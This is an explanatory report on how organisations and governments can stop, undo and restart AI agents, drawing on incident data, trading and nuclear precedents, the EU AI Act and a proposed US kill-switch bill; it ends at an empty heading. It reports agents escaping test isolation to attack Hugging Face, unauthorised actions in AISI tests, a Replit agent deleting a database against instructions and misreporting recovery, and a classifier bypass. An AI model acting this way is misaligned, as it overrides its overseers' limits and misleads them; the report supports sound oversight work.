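In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, stopped an attack by agents it did not control. The agents were running in OpenAI's internal cyber tests, which had reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other began exchanging messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

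Hugging Face had no authority over OpenAI's agents, but it was entitled to protect its own systems, and signs of an intrusion were enough evidence to act on. It didn't have to find out who the attacker was, or whether the attacker was a person. However, it couldn't shut down agents running on someone else's computers. OpenAI had authority over the agents but didn't yet know that they were responsible. When OpenAI later paused its own work, Hugging Face had already ended the intrusion.

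Perez notes that someone could also have intervened in this case by interrupting the channel the agents used to communicate. This option matters for any group of agents, because stopping them one at a time may leave the others with the messages and files they need to continue.

On 28 July, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. The most serious, according to CIR Magazine, was a failed attempt to attack an open-source software project through its supply chain. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

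That hour isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's four days, because it starts at the discovery rather than at the agents' first action, and because far fewer agents were involved. Still, AISI had an advantage that is easy to copy. The organisation that ran the agents also employed the people who watched the outgoing traffic, so it had both the evidence and the controls.

Someone outside the refund company, such as its bank, may notice a strange run of payments before anyone at the company does. The bank needs an emergency number that reaches the on-call engineer, and the engineer needs permission to act on an outside warning without waiting for the system owner to wake up.

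### How much suspicion is enough?

Chemical plants set many shutdown thresholds in advance, so nobody has to argue about the evidence while the pressure is rising. Someone may still have to interpret an alarm. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure, but the operators attributed them to a familiar problem with condensed water. A release of toxic gas killed four workers.

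Perez describes agents that drift from their task through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. He cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. The result is promising, but a controlled study can't establish how well such a monitor would work in a busy company.

Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggested simpler warning signs to IT Brew: an agent suddenly calls its tools more often, transfers unusually large amounts of data, or is repeatedly denied permission. The refund company could add others, such as several refunds to one customer or a rise in complaints. It can set a limit for each sign in advance and have the payment system block new payments when the agent reaches one.

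For everything else, a person has to judge. Let *p* be the probability that something is really wrong, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping for no reason. If the loss and the cost are all that matter, the engineer should stop the agent when

*p·L* > (1 − *p*)·*C*, which means when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose a faulty agent would pay out another €3,000 before the engineer could reach the system owner, and a needless stop costs €150 in staff time and delays. The engineer should then stop the agent if there is more than about a 5% chance that something is wrong. This rule would save money even if most of the stops were false alarms. If a needless stop cost €12,000, as it might for an agent that runs a production line, the threshold would be 80%.

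A company therefore shouldn't judge its engineers by how many of their stops were justified, because an engineer who is right every time is probably waiting too long. Making stops less disruptive, for example by blocking payments while the agent continues to prepare them, lowers *C* and lets people act on weaker evidence.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that contained 1,480 incidents in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 using the same written rules. He excluded 187 of these because AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

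In 972 of these incidents, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. For example, a security robot hit a small child in a California shopping mall in 2016 and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as having no stop.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions such as a company withdrawing its own system. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34. Only 32 came from a technical mechanism that halted the system in real time, the closest thing in the data to a kill switch.

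Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it, as at Davis station. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but something was missing. The gap was legal or institutional if the means to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and technical if someone would first have had to build the means.

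| Type of incident | Authority was missing | Technology was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All four types together | 506 | 126 |
| Agentic systems only, across all four types | 5 | 30 |

The result for agents is weak evidence that companies using them for office work mainly need better technology, because Perez counts any system as agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. A car that can't detect a lorry in time has little in common with a refund agent, whose payments a company can block with ordinary software.

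The overall result depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. He treated the spread of AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a way to enforce that duty across borders. Someone could reasonably object that no technology can reliably screen out such content beforehand. Claude mentions this rule in its explanations for 331 of the 506 legal cases. Without those, 175 legal and 126 technical cases remain, so the legal share falls from 80% to about 58%, which is still a majority.

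Perez acknowledges other weaknesses. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. He has no measure of their agreement on the legal and technical labels. He re-examined 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five. He hadn't planned the breakdown by type of harm and autonomy in advance, and the models' labels for autonomy were among the least reliable.

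The 80% figure also isn't the chance that an AI system will go unstopped, because a stop that works quietly is less likely to produce a news report and so may never enter the database. But Perez generally resolved doubtful cases against his own argument. Resolving them the other way would have raised the share with no stop to about 86%.

Agentic systems had the highest rate of stops, 32% compared with 18% for systems that weren't agentic. Perez doesn't know whether people watch autonomous machines more closely or the machines are more dangerous. The 340 unused stops seem to me the most useful number for an organisation, because it can reduce them without new laws or inventions by telling its staff where the control is and that they are allowed to use it.

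### Cancelling every order at once

Stock markets already have rules for software that acts faster than people can follow. In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it connects to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order.

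The regulation also requires the firm's compliance staff to have direct access to the control or to be able at all times to contact someone who has it. Someone outside the trading desk can therefore alert a person who can act, even if the traders want to continue. A companion regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a firm's orders at its request if the firm can't cancel them itself. This is a good model for the refund company's arrangement with its card processor.

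The American rule, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires brokers with market access to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it exceeds set credit or capital limits or appears to be a mistake. The rule doesn't spell out a button that cancels everything, although people often mention it alongside the European rule. The provision most relevant to AI agents requires these controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so the broker can't leave them to the customer whose orders they check.

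In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of orders into the market over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had no clear procedure for deciding to stop trading first and look for the cause afterwards. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made things worse. According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but the firm hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

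Unfinished work is easier to cancel in trading than in an office. An unexecuted order sits at a known venue in a standard form, and the venue has a command for cancelling it. An agent's unfinished work may include emails, bookings and database changes in a dozen services, most of which have no such command. The refund company can make payments easier to cancel by queuing each one for ten minutes before releasing it. At three refunds a minute, about 30 would be in the queue at any time, and the engineer could cancel them all at once. The messages telling customers that their money is on its way would be harder to cancel, unless the company holds those back too.

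### Testing whether the stop works

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill before an agent gets access to any system. The organisation tells the agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach the systems and is no longer doing anything. The second check is needed because an agent can report that it has stopped while its helpers carry on. The organisation should run the drill with the agents working together, because in the Hugging Face case, tests of single agents could have missed what several hundred did as a group.

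The refund company could run such a drill with 100 invented customers and a copy of the payment system that can't move real money. The agent and its two helpers begin paying refunds, and the on-call engineer uses the stop control at a moment the three can't predict. Someone else watches the payment system's log, because the agent's account isn't independent evidence. After the credentials are revoked, the log should show no accepted payments from any of the three.

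The observer should then wait, because a program that restarts automatically may come back after a minute, and a task the agent scheduled for midnight won't appear until then. The company should check the queue of held payments, the helpers' sessions and any messages waiting to go out. The failed stop test of Joshi's harness is a reason to look beyond the main program.

The drill should test the people as well. One drill could begin with a late-evening call from someone playing the bank to an engineer who didn't build the agent. Another could begin with the vendor's website unavailable. In each case the company should measure the time from the first warning to the last payment, including the time the engineer spends looking for the right control or asking for permission. If the engineer takes 25 minutes to give the stop command, 75 more refunds will have entered the queue at three a minute,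 and about 45 of those will already have left it, even if the agent stops two seconds after the command.

The company should repeat the drill whenever it gives the agent a new tool or the vendor changes the software, since either can give the agent a way to act that the old stop doesn't reach. Support staff, including those who work nights, should take part at least once, because they are the most likely to face a problem, like the riders at Davis station, without ever having seen anyone press the button.

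## Who may undo an agent's work, and who may restart it?

A stop prevents an agent's next action but does not undo completed ones. The software blog tianpan.co describes a user who clicks Stop because an agent misunderstood a request. By then the agent has sent two emails and added a meeting to the user's calendar, and a chat message may still go out before the stop takes effect. The blog recommends that the screen show what the agent finished, what is still in progress and what the user can undo. In a company, different people may have to undo different items on that list.

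### Three kinds of action

An organisation can reverse some actions by restoring a saved state. If the refund agent overwrites 500 billing records and the company has a copy from an hour earlier, it can put the old records back. Other actions are compensable, meaning the organisation can only offset them with a second action. If the agent pays €60 to the wrong customer, the company can ask for the money back, but the customer has to deal with both payments. The remaining actions are irreversible. Once a customer has read a message promising her €60, the company can send a correction but can't make her forget the promise.

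*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary applications, uses similar categories. Its rollback screen marks the effects that the software can't offset, so that users don't assume one click will undo everything.

Sources disagree about whether a payment can be undone. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, treats payments and external emails as unrecoverable. The tianpan.co blog treats a completed charge as compensable because the seller can refund it. The difference seems to depend on who has the money. A shop that has wrongly charged a customer can return the money without her help, but the refund company has already paid the customer and needs her cooperation to get the money back.

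Someone also has to decide which category each tool belongs to. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that the standard warns against relying on these labels unless their source is trustworthy, so the system owner at the refund company should check the vendor's labels. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations classify actions in advance and require explicit authorisation for any that they can't compensate.

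### Snapshots, staged release and compensating transactions

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Neon, a database company, recommends taking one at the start of each agent session and before any change to the database's structure. If something goes wrong, someone chooses a snapshot from before the mistake, checks it and restores it. According to Neon, Replit lets people preview an earlier version by opening the old data in a temporary copy, where they can test it without touching the live database.

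Restoring a snapshot also removes correct changes made after it was taken. Suppose the refund company saves its billing records at 9:00 and stops the agent at 11:00, after the agent has made 200 payments. Restoring the 9:00 copy removes the agent's mistakes from the records, along with any address updates customers made after 9:00 and all records of the 200 payments. The customers still have the money, and if the agent restarts from the restored records, it may pay all 200 again.

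*Revisable by Design* (2026) explains this by distinguishing an agent's information from the changes it has made in the outside world, since restoring one doesn't restore the other. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, also warns that agents can repeat irreversible actions after a restart. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey classified described any way to roll back. A simple protection is to give each refund a permanent reference number and have the payment system reject any number it has already paid. The payment system must keep its list of paid numbers outside the snapshot.

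Staged release limits how much there is to undo. The agent could pay ten refunds and wait while the support manager compares them with the customers' contracts, then pay another 50 and wait again. If a fault affects every refund, the company discovers it after at most ten wrong payments. Early checks are less likely to catch rare faults. If one refund in 50 is wrong, there is about an 82% chance that the first ten contain no errors, and about a 30% chance that the first 60 contain none.

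Compensating transactions come from a 1987 database design by Garcia-Molina and Salem called a saga. A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that offsets it. A refund might have four steps:

| Step | Offsetting action |
|---|---|
| Reserve the money in the daily budget | Release the reservation |
| Record the refund in the billing system | Add an entry that reverses it |
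| Pay the customer | Ask for the money back |
| Email the customer | Send a correction |

If the payment fails, the software reverses the billing entry and then releases the reservation. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The company should leave the payment and email until last, since they are the hardest to offset.

CoAgent requires a tool's builder to write its undo procedure in advance. Before each action, the tool saves what it would need to reverse it. For example, it copies a database before deleting it, because nobody could reconstruct the contents afterwards. The software discards the copy once the session's changes become final. At the refund company, the support manager's acceptance of the work could make the changes final, so he would need to know that the work can't be undone after he accepts it.

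SagaLLM, another system, uses a language model to find the offsetting action and the details it needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model could invent either one. The tianpan.co blog also says the person who connects a tool should write the undo procedure. Even a well-written procedure can fail, for instance if a customer has closed her account, so a person has to take over when the software can't finish.

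### 340 refunds, partly paid

Suppose the refund agent is processing a batch of 340 refunds, averaging €40, when the engineer notices that it is using an old price list and stops it. The payment system's records, not the agent's summary, show how far each refund has got. All figures are illustrative.

| State of the refunds | Number | Total | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsent, in the company's own queue | 80 | €3,200 | The on-call engineer can delete them |
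| Pending at the payment processor | 60 | €2,400 | The processor can cancel them, if its rules still allow it |
| Paid | 200 | €8,000 | The finance controller can decide whether to ask for money back |

The engineer can delete the 80 unsent refunds without consulting anyone, because the company hasn't paid them yet and can prepare them again later. But if the agent has already emailed all 340 customers to say their money is coming, 80 people now expect a payment that the engineer has cancelled. The company still owes many of them a refund, even if the amount was wrong. The support manager should decide what to tell them.

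For the 60 pending refunds, the company can only request cancellation. Whether the processor can still cancel them depends on its contract and systems, so the finance controller should treat them as potentially paid until the processor confirms otherwise. She also needs a login separate from the agent's, so that she can request cancellations after the engineer has revoked the agent's credentials. If the processor cancels 45 and the other 15 go through, she will have 215 paid refunds to consider.

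Paid refunds need a different decision, because most of them may be correct. Suppose a check of the original 200 finds that 150 were right and 50 were too large by an average of €20, or €1,000 in total. Reclaiming the whole €8,000 would take money from customers who are entitled to it. Asking for the excess back benefits the company when *q·x* > *c*, where *q* is the fraction of customers who repay, *x* is the average overpayment, and *c* is the cost of contacting a customer. With *c* at €10 and *q* at 60%, the overpayment has to exceed about €17. Asking all 50 customers would bring in €600 and cost €500, before counting anyone who cancels a subscription in annoyance. The finance controller could reasonably let customers keep the excess.

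She may need legal advice before deciding otherwise. Many legal systems let a payer recover money paid by mistake, but a customer may have a defence if they spent it in good faith or if the agent promised them a specific amount. The engineer probably knows the most about what went wrong, but that doesn't qualify her to decide whether to demand money from customers.

### Replit's wrong answer about recovery

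In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. According to SaaStr's account, after nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the live data, including 1,206 records of executives. Lemkin had told the agent to freeze the code and had given it eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent then told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that he couldn't restore it.

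The agent was wrong. In posts from 18 July that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin reported the agent's claim and then wrote that "the rollback did work." Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in his own post and called it unacceptable. Fortune (2025) and SFist (2025) agree that the data was recovered but differ on who recovered it. Fortune reports that Lemkin did it manually, while SFist reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup.

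The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent couldn't read Replit's internal documentation, so it couldn't reliably tell Lemkin what was possible. He had the authority and the means to restore the database, but the agent's answer nearly stopped him from trying. Whoever holds rollback authority should therefore get information about backups from the backup system or its provider, and practise restoring data before an emergency.

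Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so an agent's experiments wouldn't affect live data by default. Under its current data recovery rules, anyone who can edit a workspace app's database can also restore it, which is convenient but lets one person replace every record at once. After restoring a production database to an earlier time, users can go back further but can't return to the newer data. If they restore a daily backup instead, the replaced data still exists, but only Replit's support staff can bring it back. A company could sensibly let many people edit records but require two people to agree before anyone restores the whole database.

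Sometimes only the provider can undo the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent had found a login token that gave it access to the whole account at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but the older route that the agent used deleted data immediately and made the customer's backups appear unavailable. Railway still had separate emergency backups.

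*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that PocketOS's founder described 30 hours of disruption. Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with the founder. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to both routes. Customers of other providers should find out in advance which backups exist, who can restore them and how to reach that person at night.

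### Knight Capital's attempted rollback

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains why Knight increased its losses by removing new software from working servers. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Before 1 August 2012, Knight was installing new code on eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the installation. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Power Peg split large orders into smaller ones, but after a change in 2005 it no longer detected when an order was complete. On 1 August the seven updated servers handled flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders.

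Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, a natural response when trouble starts soon after an update. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, which had been harmless only because nobody was sending it flagged orders. Flagged orders were now arriving, so the seven servers began running Power Peg as well.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the losses. A second check of a rollback makes sense for the same reason, but it takes time, and Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. It is safer to let one person disconnect the system immediately, then have a second person check the rollback before anything reconnects.

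The staged release didn't help much either. The trading programme that needed the new code was due to start on 1 August, so the earlier stages probably couldn't show how flagged orders would behave. If the refund company releases an update in stages, each stage should include real or realistic refunds, and someone should compare the results with the contracts.

### When may a stopped agent run again?

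Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. He contrasts this with the staged return of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026, which depended on new evidence. Nuclear power and aviation have had formal restart rules for decades.

Two failures at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey show why the evidence for a restart matters. On 22 February 1983, a reactor's automatic shutdown system failed, but an operator happened to shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment. Staff restarted the reactor without noticing the failure. Three days later the system failed again, and operators had to intervene.

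The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of nuclear plants in Generic Letter 83-28 to describe how they review unplanned shutdowns before a restart. The review had to include criteria for restarting, the responsibilities of the people involved, and a comparison between what the plant did and what it should have done. If staff couldn't identify the cause, they had to consult a separate competent group before restarting. The plant's operator could decide whether to restart after an ordinary shutdown. But under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36, a reactor that exceeds a safety limit can't resume operation without the Commission's authorisation.

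Aviation regulators also set conditions for returning aircraft to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes and lifted the order in November 2020. Before an airline could fly passengers on a grounded aircraft again, it had to install new flight-control software, make other changes and complete a test flight. US approval didn't automatically apply elsewhere, and the European regulator made its own decision in January 2021.

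| Field | Who allows the restart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor after an ordinary shutdown | The plant's operator | A review of the cause and of how the equipment behaved |
| Reactor after exceeding a safety limit | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A review of the cause and the corrective action |
| Grounded 737 MAX | Each aviation authority, for its own jurisdiction | Design changes, then checks on each aircraft |

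The refund company can likewise require higher approval to restart the agent after a more serious stop. If the engineer stopped the agent because of an unusual number of payments that turned out to be correct, the system owner could approve the restart alone. If the agent sent wrong payments, the finance controller should agree too, because the next mistake would also cost money she is responsible for. If nobody can find the cause, someone who didn't build or manage the agent should review the evidence before it restarts.

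The earlier stopping example, with €3,000 at risk and a delay costing €150, gave a threshold of 5%. The system owner should wait to restart the agent until the chance of a remaining fault falls below that same threshold. A staged restart requires less evidence that the fault is gone. If the agent may pay only ten refunds of €40 before someone checks them, it can lose at most €400, and the threshold rises to about 27%.

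Requiring the person who stopped the agent to agree to a restart would help protect against a system owner who dismisses the warning signs the engineer saw because of pressure to finish the refunds. But the engineer may have gone off shift, or may know little about the fault that the investigation found. Because anyone in support or finance can press the stop button, the rule would also let one mistaken employee keep the agent stopped indefinitely. Some people might hesitate to press the button if doing so committed them to a long dispute.

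American airline maintenance rules are a better model. For certain critical repairs, someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it. The airline must also ensure that only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule the inspector. At the refund company, the engineer could record why she stopped the agent, and the system owner would have to answer her concern before restarting it. If she still objects, a director responsible for both of them should decide, and the agent should stay stopped until then.

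## What does the law require, and when can a government order a stop?

The refund company can choose most of these arrangements itself, because few laws specify who must be able to stop an AI system or let it restart. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they cover only high-risk systems. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery. An agent that corrects billing errors probably isn't high-risk, but one that the company used to screen job applicants almost certainly would be.

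### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to the provider, in this case the vendor of the screening agent. The vendor must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the agent's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a screening agent, it might mean that no rejection letters are half sent and every application is still on file.

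Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest safeguard, because in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, the programmers who missed hidden defects were often confident that they had checked properly.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the company that uses the agent, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to pause the agent wouldn't meet this standard, and neither would a director who has never learned how the agent works. But the Act sets no minimum number of mistakes the overseers must catch, so a company could formally comply without knowing whether its oversight works.

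These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to hiring and the other uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until those dates, the Act doesn't require vendors to supply the stop button.

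Once the duties apply, Article 26(5) will require a deployer to suspend its use of a system, and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority, if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may still create a risk. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover the risk. A deployer might notice, for example, that its agent rejects an unusual number of older applicants, but it can't inspect the model to find out why.

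Public authorities cannot press the stop button themselves, but national authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling systems already in use. The deadline for a system that breaks the rules can be as long as fifteen working days, which is far too long when an agent is doing damage by the minute. The European Commission can separately require the provider of a general-purpose model, the kind on which vendors build agents, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

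The duty to build a stop can also move to a company that is less able to carry it out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally becomes the provider legally. If the refund company rebranded the vendor's screening agent, it would have to give its users a stop button even though the vendor still ran the software. The vendor would have to give the company technical access and information, but Perez notes that the Act ties this help to assessing the system's compliance, not to stopping it. The company should therefore put the vendor's help with stopping into the contract.

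### Seven binding rules among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI governance. Only seven of them contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible.

| Law | Who can or must stop what | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers suspend their own use; authorities can take systems and models off the market | The system presents a risk or breaks the rules |
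| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown | To prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
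| China's measures on generative AI (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service; regulators can also order a stop | A major security threat, for providers; refusal to correct a fault, for regulators |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke a licence within 96 hours | A licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output |

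Only the EU Act, the older Korean Act and the Vietnamese law act directly on a running AI system. The others act on a service or on someone's right to use it. Under the Californian law, for instance, a customer can lose its licence while the system keeps running for everyone else.

Perez finds that none of the forty fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, and when the system may run again. The EU Act comes closest to covering coordination, but it mostly specifies who must notify whom. Providers have up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. The only law in force that even partly covers preservation is China's 2026 requirement that a provider store the relevant records when it limits or stops a service.

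Coordinating a stop is difficult because the agent's program, the model and the servers may belong to different companies. Perez compares this with the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but only voluntarily. One participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything", because members would have left. No instrument in the survey covers the servers an agent runs on, the processors or the power supply, and none requires the companies that share a deployment to help each other stop it.

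The survey leaves out laws that regulate an existing activity, such as driving, even when AI performs it. Texas officials, for example, can suspend the authorisation of an automated vehicle that isn't safe to operate. The European rules on trading algorithms in an earlier section are another example. A regulator may therefore be able to stop a company's agent even if no AI law applies. The refund company should check the rules on payments and consumer protection before it checks the AI Act.

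According to Perez, no American law made specifically for AI lets an official stop a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. But neither law lets that authority interrupt the model or specifies what the authority should do with the report.

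### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Without any such law, the US government got Anthropic to stop a running model in June 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and at reasoning about biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had released it in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released publicly on 9 June, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

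On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The government's reason was that someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. It didn't publish the directive or disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

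Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated the fix. The government loosened the restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. These steps resembled the restart rules for nuclear plants and aircraft, but no law required any of them.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the stop was justified, because the government hasn't published the evidence that would settle it. If the bypass let strangers use the model's full hacking ability, a short withdrawal was a reasonable sacrifice to prevent a serious attack. If other public models could already do the same things, the withdrawal prevented very little.

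The choice of an export-control order is easier to criticise, because it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners when an American could have used the bypass just as well. The directive worked as a general stop only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to, the directive would have cut off foreign cyber-defenders and left the danger in place for millions of people.

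OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that month, under protest, at the government's request. The delay was based on voluntary agreements. An executive order that President Trump had signed a week before the directive gave no basis for the directive or the delay, as it states that it does not authorise mandatory government approval of new models.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives to give the government an explicit power to stop an AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system or builds one into its own product, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous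 calendar year. The bill exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The refund company would fall far below these limits, and its vendor probably would too. The developer of the model behind the agent might well be covered, so a stop order could still affect the refund agent.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

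- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The bill sets out four kinds of covered incident:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
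- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms that monitor it or shut it down;
- people lose control of the system, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The fourth kind has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it might include the agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's email, if that agent ran on a covered model. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

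The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order on its own systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*; officials couldn't shut the model down themselves. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the government that it had complied. Officials could then verify this by audit or inspection.

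A company that disagreed could petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and no decision by then would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the order if it filed within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, which include defying an order.

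This allocation of authority is much clearer than the one in June. It identifies who decides, whom they must consult and where the company can appeal. It also deals with preservation, which most existing laws ignore. But Perez notes that an order would have no time limit and no conditions for restarting. It couldn't be addressed to companies that supply only computing power or connections to tools. And the government would have to wait until an incident had happened, even if it had good evidence that one was imminent.

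The bill might not have helped with either of the events that prompted it. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models. But the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the break-in began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. OpenAI's critics could reply that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. They would still have to show that the model, which nobody outside OpenAI could use, met the bill's requirement that the company offer it to others.

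Fable 5 doesn't fit the bill well either, because the government was worried that people could get around the model's safeguards, and the bill's four incidents mostly concern what a system itself does. Congress could fix both problems by covering escapes from testing and by allowing a short, reviewable order when there is strong evidence of imminent harm.

### Where the proposals stand

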